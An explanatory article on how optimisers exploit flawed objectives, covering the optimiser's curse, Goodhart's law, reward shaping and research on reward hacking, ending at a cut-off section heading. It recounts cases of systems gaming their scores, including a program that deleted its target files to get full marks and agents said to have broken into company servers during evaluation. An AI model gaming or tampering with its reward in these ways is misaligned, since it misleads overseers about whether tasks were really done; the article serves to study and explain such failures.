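# Risks from optimisers that maximise a fixed, specified objective

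## Search, planning and the objective they are given

An optimiser is a procedure that searches a set of candidate solutions for the one with the best score. Route planners, chess programs and the algorithms that train modern AI systems are all optimisers, and each needs a person to supply the scoring rule, known as the objective. People can rarely write down everything they want, so the objective is nearly always a simplification, and the software that computes it may contain mistakes. Strong optimisers often find flaws that weak ones miss, because a candidate that exploits a flaw scores higher than an equally good one that does not, and the optimiser returns the highest-scoring candidate it finds. In one documented case, a 1994 simulation, the programmer hoped that creatures would walk to a target, but they reached it by falling over. In another, AI agents under evaluation broke into the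 servers of the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Candidates, scores and a rule for choosing

Researchers disagree about what counts as an optimiser. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the word is "notoriously difficult to define". One candidate definition draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which says, roughly, that a thing has goals if treating it as though it does is a good way to predict it. Hubinger and his co-authors preferred a mechanical definition, in which a system is an optimiser if it internally runs some sort of search according to an objective. The mechanical definition seems more useful for engineering, because an engineer can point to the search and the objective in the code.

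The parts are a set of candidates X, an objective f that assigns a number to each candidate x, and a rule for choosing on the strength of those numbers. The usual rule is to take the highest:

chosen candidate = argmax f(x), over all x in X

"Argmax" is short for "argument of the maximum", meaning the candidate at which f is largest, as opposed to the largest value itself. Suppose three routes take 20, 25 and 40 minutes and the objective is minus the travel time. The maximum is −20; the argmax is the 20-minute route. (The minus sign is also why it makes no difference whether engineers talk of maximising a score or minimising a cost.)

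In planning, the candidates are sequences of actions, and nobody can score a sequence of actions without predicting what it would lead to. The objective then has two pieces, a model M that predicts the outcome of a plan p and a function U that scores outcomes:

chosen plan = argmax U(M(p)), over all plans p

A plan can rank highest because it is good, because M predicts something that would not happen, or because U assigns the outcome a higher value than the people concerned would.

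*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), a paper on the theory of search, lists "fitness function" and "cost function" among the names that different fields use for f. It defines a search algorithm as a function that takes the points tried so far, with their scores, and returns a new point to try. Under this definition, the algorithm needs a score for each point it tries but does not need the formula for f. The paper notes that in practice people often do not know the formula explicitly either.

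The argmax is also an idealisation. Most sets of candidates are far too large to search completely, so a real search returns the best candidate it managed to reach. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) makes this point about AI agents. An agent's candidates are sequences of actions, and tool failures, memory limits and invalid actions all reduce the set of sequences it can try. A flaw in an objective can therefore go unnoticed for years and become a problem when a better search procedure, or more computing time, lets the search reach the candidates that the flaw affects.

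### How different algorithms use the objective

Exhaustive search scores every candidate and keeps the best. This is practical for a few million candidates but not for most planning problems, because the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. With 30 options at each step, there are about 590 trillion ten-step plans.

Tree search builds plans one step at a time. Each partial plan is a node, each possible next step is a branch, and the algorithm uses scores to decide which branches to explore further. Sometimes it can discard a branch without risk of missing the best plan. *OPUS*, a paper on exact search, describes an algorithm that calculates an upper limit on the score of anything below each node and skips those descendants if the limit is lower than the best score already found. Most large searches have no such guarantee. *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem*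 (2025) searches over prompts for a language model. It starts from a seed prompt, applies four editing operations to get four new prompts, scores each on a set of validation examples, and keeps expanding only the few best. This method, called beam search, can discard a mediocre prompt whose descendants would have been excellent.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, initially random. It scores each candidate with a fitness function, discards the low scorers, and replaces them with mutated or recombined copies of the high scorers. *Better Software Analytics via "DUO"* (2018) recommends this kind of search for software, on the grounds that every "if" statement divides a program's behaviour into regions with different properties, so methods that rely on smooth slopes fail. For software, the fitness function can be a model of the program or the program itself, run on a benchmark.

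Reinforcement learning looks different but has the same parts. An agent acts in an environment, and after each action it receives a number, the reward. The candidates are policies, that is, rules for choosing an action in each situation, and the objective is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. As with the spare definition of search above, the agent needs only the numbers. If some odd behaviour happens to produce a lot of reward, training will strengthen it whether or not anyone, the agent included, understands why the reward was high.

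In all of these algorithms, a consideration that leaves the score unchanged can hardly affect the result. The starting point and the order of the search also have some influence, and some remedies rely on this. If a robot's designers care about the vase on the table but the objective does not mention vases, the search will give no weight to whether a plan breaks the vase, and will prefer a plan that breaks it if that plan is a fraction of a second quicker.

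### Direct and amortised optimisation

A chess program that examines thousands of continuations before each move is doing direct optimisation, which means searching for the best-scoring option at the moment of decision. A strong human player who moves after a glance at the board relies instead on years of practice, which have taught them which moves tend to work in similar positions. The machine-learning counterpart is amortised optimisation, in which a system learns in advance a function that goes straight from problem to answer. The term is borrowed from accounting because training takes a lot of computation but is done once, and its results are used for many later answers that each take little. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, reports that this is many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem afresh, provided that the problems resemble one another.

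A flawed objective affects direct and amortised optimisers differently. A direct optimiser uses its objective at every decision, and more computing time can lead it to a plan unlike any it has produced before, so the quality of the objective is almost all that protects its users. In an amortised optimiser, such as a trained network, the objective is applied during training. When the network answers a question, it produces the sort of output that earned reward in the past rather than comparing answers by expected reward. Its behaviour in unfamiliar situations depends on how well its training generalises, so its training data matter as well as its reward. However, training might produce a network that runs a search internally, in which case the amortised system would contain a direct optimiser that nobody had written.

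Few powerful systems use only direct or only amortised optimisation. Direct search alone has too many plans to evaluate, and a learned function alone cannot generalise far beyond its examples. Programs for games such as Go combine the two. A trained network proposes a few promising moves and estimates how good the resulting positions are, and the search concentrates on those moves. Language models are amortised by design, but a developer can add some direct optimisation by having them draft many answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

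A trained network can also write a direct optimiser. The system prompt in *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (2026) gives a language-model agent 15 variables with their bounds, a Python function that scores any setting of them, and an instruction to minimise the score subject to one hard constraint. The prompt instructs the agent to write and run its own search program rather than guess settings by hand, and to improve the program over several turns using the results. An external evaluator rescores each setting the agent submits. Flaws in the scoring function therefore raise the same concerns as in other direct optimisation, with a capable agent designing the search.

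### Russell's standard model

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, describes a standard model of AI in which people decide on the objectives and the machine works out how to reach them. The better its choices serve those objectives, the more intelligent the machine is considered. A route planner gets a cost function and a destination and finds the sequence of steps with the lowest total cost. A reinforcement learner gets a reward function and a discount factor and finds a policy. The same pattern appears outside AI, where control theorists minimise costs, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise utility, all with an objective that someone wrote down beforehand.

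Russell thinks the standard model is unworkable as a basis for further progress. It does well in simulated chess, where the rules define winning completely. In the real world, he argues, people are very unlikely to specify an objective completely and correctly enough to guarantee a good outcome when a more capable machine pursues it. His main example is the software that selects content on social media. Operators typically have it maximise clicks or something close to clicks, and Russell argues that it will learn both to suit users and to change them so that their clicks are more predictable. He is more tentative about the consequences, saying only that the effect "may" contribute to polarisation. The example illustrates the gap between clicks and what users would want on reflection better than it shows how much damage the gap has done. Russell proposes building machines that remain uncertain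 about the objective.

An optimiser's objective stays fixed within any single run, but developers rewrite it between runs when they notice the system misbehaving. Defenders of ordinary engineering practice therefore argue that objectives are not really fixed. Rewriting works tolerably well when the misbehaviour is visible and does little harm, but it comes after the damage. Russell also grants that the standard model would be fine if people could state an objective completely and correctly, so his argument depends on how often they can.

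### What people want, what they write, what the software computes

Two different mistakes can make a score fail to measure what it was meant to, and a phone's route planner illustrates both.

A driver wants to reach a friend's house soon, by a road that is not frightening, and without being a nuisance to the people who live along it. The driver has probably never put this goal into words, and the route planner's programmers gave it a simpler objective, to minimise travel time. One afternoon the planner sends the driver along a single-track lane past a primary school just as the children are coming out, because this saves forty seconds. The planner has computed the travel time correctly, but its objective leaves out other things the driver cares about. This mismatch between the objective as written and the intended goal is called a specification error.

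Now suppose someone entering the map data typed 130 km/h instead of 30 for a residential street six kilometres long. Driving down it takes 12 minutes, but the software calculates less than 3. "Minimise travel time" is as good an objective as it was before, but the search is now minimising an incorrect estimate of travel time. This is an implementation error because the objective as computed differs from the objective as written.

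The distinction matters because the two kinds of error need different repairs. A better map will not make the planner account for schoolchildren, and nobody will find the typing mistake by thinking about what drivers value. The distinction can blur when the objective is itself a neural network trained on people's judgements, because there is no formula to compare it with, and telling the two kinds of error apart then takes some care.

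The typing mistake also shows why search makes errors worse. The map might hold a hundred thousand correct speed limits and a single wrong one. Someone who chose roads at random would hardly ever use the street with the wrong limit, but the route planner will send nearly every driver going remotely that way down it, because it calculates that the street is the fastest road in town.

### The optimiser's curse

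The same effect appears when nobody has made a mistake and the scores are only slightly noisy. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed this for business decisions in which analysts estimate the value of several options and the firm takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, the option the firm picks will on average be worth less than estimated.

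If three options are each worth exactly zero, and the error in each estimate is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. All of that 0.85 is error. With ten options, the average rises to 1.54. Adding options makes it more likely that at least one estimate has a large positive error, and the firm favours such errors when it picks the option with the highest estimate.

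Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the proof in two steps. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. The overestimate on A is its estimate minus its true value. Replacing A's true value with B's, which is at least as large, cannot increase this difference. Nor can replacing A's estimate with B's, which is at most as large. This leaves B's estimate minus B's true value, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The overestimate on A therefore averages zero or more. The proof's only assumption about the errors is that they average zero.

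In realistic problems the options differ in value, so search also does some good. Suppose that each plan's true value and its scoring error are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and that its score is the sum of the two. The variances add up to 2, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The best of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the best of ten scores averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.2. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so a plan with score s is worth s/2 on average, and the winning plan is worth about 1.1 on average. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

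| Plans scored | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner | Average true value of the best plan available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

When the search covers 1,000 plans instead of 10, the overestimate of the winning plan's value rises from 1.1 to 2.3, and the plan's true value also rises from 1.1 to 2.3. More searching therefore helps someone who only wants a good plan. But it increases the error for someone who needs to know how good the plan is, for example because it must clear a safety threshold.

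Whether further search helps depends on how the errors in the score are distributed. If they are normally distributed, a very high score always reflects some merit, but if huge errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, the top scores can be almost all error and further search can be useless or even harmful, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*.

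When the options' true values lie far apart, noise seldom changes which one wins, and the disappointment shrinks, though more slowly than the original paper reported. For three options worth −1, 0 and 1, the 2006 figure was 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, raised it to 0.54 after a reader found an error in their simulation. Errors that all options share do less harm. If an oil company overestimates the oil in a field, every plan for developing that field looks better by a similar amount, so the ranking stays the same.

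The textbook remedy is to treat each score as evidence and combine it, by Bayes' rule, with a prior expectation about how good such options usually are. In the example above, this means halving every score. The forecast is then right on average, but the ranking stays the same, so the choice does not improve. Bayes' rule changes the choice when some scores are noisier than others. A reader's comment on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with boxes of gold coins. One box has a reliable label of 50. Nine others have labels with a large random error, the highest of which is 60, but each holds 45 coins. Choosing the highest label means taking a noisy box and getting fewer coins than the reliable box would have given. In general, when some scores are less reliable than others, an optimiser disproportionately picks options with the least reliable scores.

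Ben-Haim objects to the remedy by asking where its probabilities would come from. A firm can estimate them from records of past projects, but a search that has just produced a new kind of plan may have no such source. A simpler safeguard is to score the winner again on fresh data. *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* does this by testing the winning prompt on examples not used in the search. The second test corrects for a score that was high by chance, but not for an error present in both sets of examples. The wrong speed limit, for instance, would pass a second check against the same map.

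### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed a version of this problem in monetary policy: a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is broader, in that any measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A measure targeted in place of a goal that is harder to measure is called a proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a proxy can diverge from the goal.

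- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy also selects for the error in it, as when a coach picks basketball players on height alone.
- Extremal: optimisation reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when the wind is too strong for the instrument that measures it.
- Causal: someone intervenes on the proxy in a way that does not carry over to the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks by altering them.
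- Adversarial: other agents with goals of their own exploit the proxy, as in colonial Hanoi, where officials paid a bounty per rat tail and rat-catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

The optimiser's curse is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, suggests that this variant is the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule applies. The paper describes the extremal variant as more worrying, because a system can behave well throughout the ordinary range and then change sharply, with little warning, once it is powerful enough to leave that range.

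*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional error does not feel like what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. The categories can also be hard to apply. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) classifies as "regressional" a coding agent that, under strong pressure for speed, writes fast code that no one can maintain. This sounds more like Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal case, because the link between speed and quality has broken down under pressure. Still, the four categories are useful for examining a failure, particularly for asking whether the proxy was noisy all along or became misleading only when the search reached a new region.

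An AI system that scores well on its objective in a way that fails the intended goal is usually said to be reward hacking. Many writers call the same thing specification gaming. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploits of the reward or of the machinery that measures it, while *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats the two terms as near-synonyms. Wang and colleagues credit Skalse and co-authors with a stricter, mathematical definition, which requires that optimising the proxy lower the true reward. A program that gains points by padding its answers, without making them any worse, is reward hacking under the looser definition but not under the stricter one. The looser definition seems closer to what developers complain about.

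*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, uses the looser term for several kinds of failure, including exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, interfering with the environment in which the program runs, and neglecting whatever goes unmeasured. Interference with the process that computes or delivers the score has its own name, reward tampering. A route planner that exploits a mistyped speed limit is hacking its reward. It would be tampering with the reward if it could edit the map and entered the 130 itself.

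Hacking does not require intent, although the word suggests it. A procedure that only compares numbers will exploit the typing mistake every time. Wang and colleagues argue that large language models add something new because they can reason about how their evaluators work. They also argue that a model that learns one shortcut may pick up a general habit of trying to satisfy the evaluator separately from doing the task. They offer the underlying account as a hypothesis.

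## Hand-written scores: evolved creatures and a boat race

The easiest objectives to study are short pieces of hand-written code, because anyone can read the code and compare it with what the search produced. Researchers in digital evolution, who run evolutionary search on simulated creatures and computer programs, have made such comparisons since the 1990s, though for a long time they mostly shared the results as funny stories. Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked the field for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). The collection is good evidence of how objectives fail but not of how often, because contributors sent in whatever had surprised them and the organisers picked the best.

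### Creatures that fell over

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. A small neural network drove each creature's joints, and evolution could change both the body and the network. Sims hoped to see limbs or snake-like movement. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid, and they fell over when the simulation started. Their height gave them potential energy, which the fall turned into speed. Some also somersaulted, which kept them moving for longer.

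This was a specification error. Falling is ordinary physics, and the code correctly computed the average speed that Sims had asked for. He had used speed as the score for locomotion, but over ten seconds it is easier to gain speed by falling than by evolving working legs. He fixed theero by letting each creature settle before scoring began, so that its initial height no longer helped.

Correcting an error in a score can introduce a new one. Krcah, who later bred creatures for jumping, first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into towers that never moved. He then scored the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures had a heavy head on a long thin pole. They improved their scores nearly tenfold by kicking off and falling head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

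### Programs and simulators

GenProg is a tool that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. The user supplies a set of tests, and a candidate's fitness is the number of tests it passes. When researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The researchers also wanted the output to contain the input numbers, but had not written a test for this, presumably because no human programmer would need one.

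Another GenProg experiment failed in its implementation. The fitness function rewarded programs whose output was close to a target output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran, and the comparison code awarded full marks when the files were missing. Closeness to the target was a sensible objective, but the code no longer computed it. This was also reward tampering, and a random change to one candidate's code was enough to produce it. (Developers now use test suites as objectives for language models too.)

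The clearest simulator bug in the collection comes from 1997, when Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums to stop it quickly without overstressing it. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The evolved controllers created forces so large that the number overflowed, exceeding what the computer could store and rolling over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot, and gave a perfect score. This was an implementation error, since low stress was the right objective and a real aircraft would have been subjected to the enormous force.

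Some cases are hard to classify. Physicists once supplied an energy model for carbon atoms as the fitness function in a search for new low-energy molecules, and the search put every atom at the same point in space. They patched the model, but the next search violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The first failure looks like an implementation error because the model did not correctly compute the energy of real carbon, but nobody had specified that atoms must not overlap either. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly distinguishes flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, and accepts that the boundary is fuzzy because rewards and constraints together define the task.

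Most of the other researchers in the collection found a patch that worked. It helped that the failures were easy to see and happened in a simulation, where trying again took little effort.

### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes the best-known example from reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well.

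The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after a boat knocked them over. It learned to turn in a wide circle, timing its laps to hit the targets just as they reappeared, so it earned their points on every lap instead of only once, as a boat racing past would. The agent repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but none of this lowered its score enough to matter. It averaged about 20 percent more points than human players, and more than anyone could earn by completing the course normally.

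The score counted the targets correctly, so the error was in the specification. OpenAI had also taken the score from a game designed for people. Human players usually want to win the race already, so the game's designers could leave winning out of the score without much harm, but the agent had only the score to guide it.

Clark and Amodei suggested that developers could train agents on human demonstrations or have people rate the agent's play. They thought a small amount of such feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. They also proposed learning a "common sense" reward from many similar games, but warned that a neural network trained to do this might assign high rewards to situations that match no reasonable goal.

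### Bonuses that circling cannot collect

A natural way to fix the boat's behaviour would be to add a bonus for progress around the course. Engineers often add such bonuses, a practice known as reward shaping, because an agent that earns a reward only at the finish may take a very long time to reach it by trial and error. But bonuses can introduce new errors. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and rewarded it for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

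In a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal after the last. Every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal gains 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 points for each move to the right, a step right gains 2 points overall and a step back still loses 1. An agent that goes back and forth therefore gains 1 point on every round trip and can score higher by never reaching the goal.

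The slides explain a remedy due to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be an estimate of how near the state is to the goal. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. When γ = 1, the bonus is just the change in potential. If moving right earns 3, moving back loses 3, and the bonuses around any loop sum to zero, much as the climbs and descents cancel on a walk that ends where it began. In Klassen's example a round trip costs 2 points again, as it did before anyone added a bonus.

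The same idea gives a proof for γ below 1. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects a discounted total bonus of

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent cannot choose its starting state, so the bonus changes every policy's expected total by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change. When γ = 1, the proof also requires that the task is certain to end in one particular final state.

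*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any other kind of bonus may make an inferior policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. The potential can be a rough guess, because a bad one may slow learning but will not change which policy is best.

The guarantee applies to flawed objectives as well as good ones. In CoastRunners, circling in the lagoon scores higher than finishing, and it would still do so if designers added a potential-based bonus for progress. A large enough prize for crossing the line might change the agent's behaviour, but it would also change the objective, and the theorem offers no assurance about the new one. Potential-based shaping therefore helps designers who already have a good objective and want to make it easier to learn. Even so, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement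 learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee.

### Variables that the objective leaves out

Sims's score left out how a creature moved, the sorting tests left out the original numbers, and the CoastRunners score left out the finish. Stuart Russell has remarked that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser will often set the others to extreme values, including any that people care about. This usually happens because those variables use up resources that the optimiser can use to improve its score.

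Suppose a machine divides 10 units of a resource between two goods, and people value the result at √a + √b, where a and b are the amounts of each. The square roots mean that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The machine's proxy counts only a.

| Units of a (the proxy) | Units of b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
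| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the machine starts with two units of a, its first increases in the proxy are real improvements, and anyone watching then would conclude that the proxy works. After the even split, each further unit it converts from b to a does more harm than good, and the last does the most harm. The machine will still convert that last unit, because the proxy rises as long as any b is left.

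Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. In their model, people care about a set of attributes of the world and are better off with more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from increasing without limit. The machine maximises a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes. If its optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could score higher by reducing an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

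Reaching the minimum is not always disastrous. In the table, the true value cannot fall below 3.16, because nobody can have less than zero units of b. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore asked when optimisation is certain to push true utility below any given level, and found two conditions. First, for each level of utility, the feasible states at least that good must form a compact set, which loosely means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can make this true. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, as a bank balance can when it goes well below zero.

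The model assumes that every attribute competes for the same resources. If a machine can improve its proxy without drawing on something people value, the argument implies no reason for it to interfere. Much of the disagreement about how far the result applies to the real world is probably about this assumption. A small, well-separated task may involve almost no such competition, while a machine that can use almost any material, money or attention would face a great deal.

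As an illustration, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The optimiser's objective included only two of these four attributes. Whichever two they chose, true utility rose for a while, levelled off and then fell below its starting point. The utility function was invented, and the calculations used no data from a real platform.

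Engineers might guard against a bad objective by rewriting it when the machine misbehaves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model this, letting a person replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case, the machine could sacrifice a great deal of an attribute the proxy omitted for a tiny gain, and the only safe course was to switch it off immediately. They could guarantee steady improvement if the machine wasted nothing and changed the world slowly compared with the interval between corrections, and if each new proxy covered the attributes that mattered most at the time. So rewriting can work, but that depends on how fast the machine acts and on people still being able to intervene.

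Neth (2026) criticised the model for considering only proxies that leave some attributes out entirely. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues responded in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) by studying proxies that increase with everything people value but weigh the attributes differently. These can fail just as badly. In the example above, the proxy 2a + b counts both goods, but moving a unit from b to a always raises it by 1, so the optimum is again ten units of a, with a true value of 3.16.

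Cross and colleagues also considered a proxy that matches people's judgements about nearly every state of the world. Their example is a railway junction with two switches, which give four possible settings. The proxy assigns three settings exactly the values that people would, but it assigns the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. A test on randomly chosen settings would usually find nothing wrong, but an optimiser would choose the collision. These results show that disastrous proxies can pass a strict test. Cross and colleagues add that the results do not show how likely training is to produce such a proxy.

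Whether a result is a disaster depends on what would have happened otherwise. If people in the two-good example would have had two units of each good without the machine, worth 2.83, then even the bad outcome of 3.16 leaves them better off. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that theoretical work usually compares an agent with the best possible result, which makes a disappointing agent hard to distinguish from a dangerous one. They propose two other reference points: the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and the usually much lower value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, as if people had never improved their surroundings. An agent's performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from the first value towards the second, and a robot that breaks a vase causes only a small fall.

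### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows how difficult it is to find a simplified objective that is safe however hard anyone optimises it. The paper calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if some switch from one policy to another would raise the expected proxy reward and lower the expected true reward. Otherwise the pair is unhackable. A pair can therefore be hackable even if no agent ever exploits it.

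Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and the robot must either clean a room or leave it, the pair is unhackable, because a worse choice never scores higher than a better one, even though cleaning the kitchen adds nothing to the score.

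This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A policy of cleaning only the attic, and only on half of all days, earns an average of 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means a policy together with all slight adjustments to its probabilities. On such a set, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each expected reward rises fastest when those frequencies change in a particular direction. If that direction differs between two reward functions, some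 small change raises one expected reward and lowers the other. The set of all randomised policies and the set of policies that score close to the maximum both contain an open set, so the result still holds when low-scoring policies are excluded.

The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies. If at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. But the proof builds that proxy from the true reward, so it is little practical help to a designer who cannot write the true reward down.

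Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict". It counts a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as evidence against the proxy, even if no search would find that policy. As an example, they note that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Later definitions can be narrower. One proof in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for instance, compares the optimised policy only with a reference policy.

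### Larger networks and lower true rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how often agents exploit a flawed proxy and whether more capable agents do so more often. They used four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a true reward for each task and nine flawed proxies of three kinds.

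- Misweighting: the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong importance, for instance by penalising acceleration too lightly.
- Ontological: the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, for instance average speed in place of average commuting time.
- Scope: the proxy measures the right thing in too few places, for instance by monitoring traffic only on the highway.

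They trained agents on the proxies, using networks of different sizes, and scored them on the true rewards. Depending on the task, the largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. With five of the nine proxies, the larger networks got lower true rewards. In four of these five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

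One of the sudden drops occurred where a slip road joins a highway. The true reward was based on commuting time and the proxy on average speed. Small networks learned to merge their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other vehicles a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, so the many vehicles on the highway no longer had to slow down. This raised the average speed but made the average commute much longer, because the stopped cars got nowhere. The designers could not have foreseen the change from the results for smaller networks.

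Other kinds of capability mattered besides size. In Riverraid, one proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, and longer training first raised and then lowered the true reward. In the traffic task, allowing finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. In most of the tasks, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even in the behaviour of agents that were exploiting the proxy, so a proxy's past record was a poor guide to whether agents would exploit it.

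Some of the five failures depend on what the researchers chose to define as the true reward. In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and the overall level of restrictions low. This counted as a failure because the true reward included the political damage from imposing restrictions before the public could see a reason for them. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, and the true reward measured financial cost. Some people would prefer the larger networks' behaviour in both cases. The traffic failures are more convincing because hardly anyone would want to be stuck waiting on a slip road.

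The networks were tiny by current standards, so the experiments are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of capability. They also do not measure how common such failures are, because Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote flawed proxies. Four of the nine proxies caused no drop in true reward as the networks grew, so a flawed proxy does not always do harm.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the failures without using the true reward. They compared a network's choices with those of a small or medium-sized network that people had judged acceptable, and treated large differences as a warning. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen bad network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent. One detector scored 89 percent on a traffic bottleneck and 45 percent on the epidemic. Every detector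 they reported scored below 60 percent on at least one task.

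## Planning with a learned evaluator: imagined games, design search and Go

Engineers often cannot write a simulator or a scoring rule for the problem they care about, so they train a neural network to predict what would happen, or how good a result would be, and search for the option with the highest predicted score. The network replaces M or U in the planning formula, argmax U(M(p)). Its mistakes are harder to find than those in Sims's scoring code, because nobody can identify them by reading its millions of parameters. A network is usually accurate on inputs that resemble its training data but may be badly wrong on others, and nothing in an ordinary search keeps it near that data.

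### A shooting game inside a network

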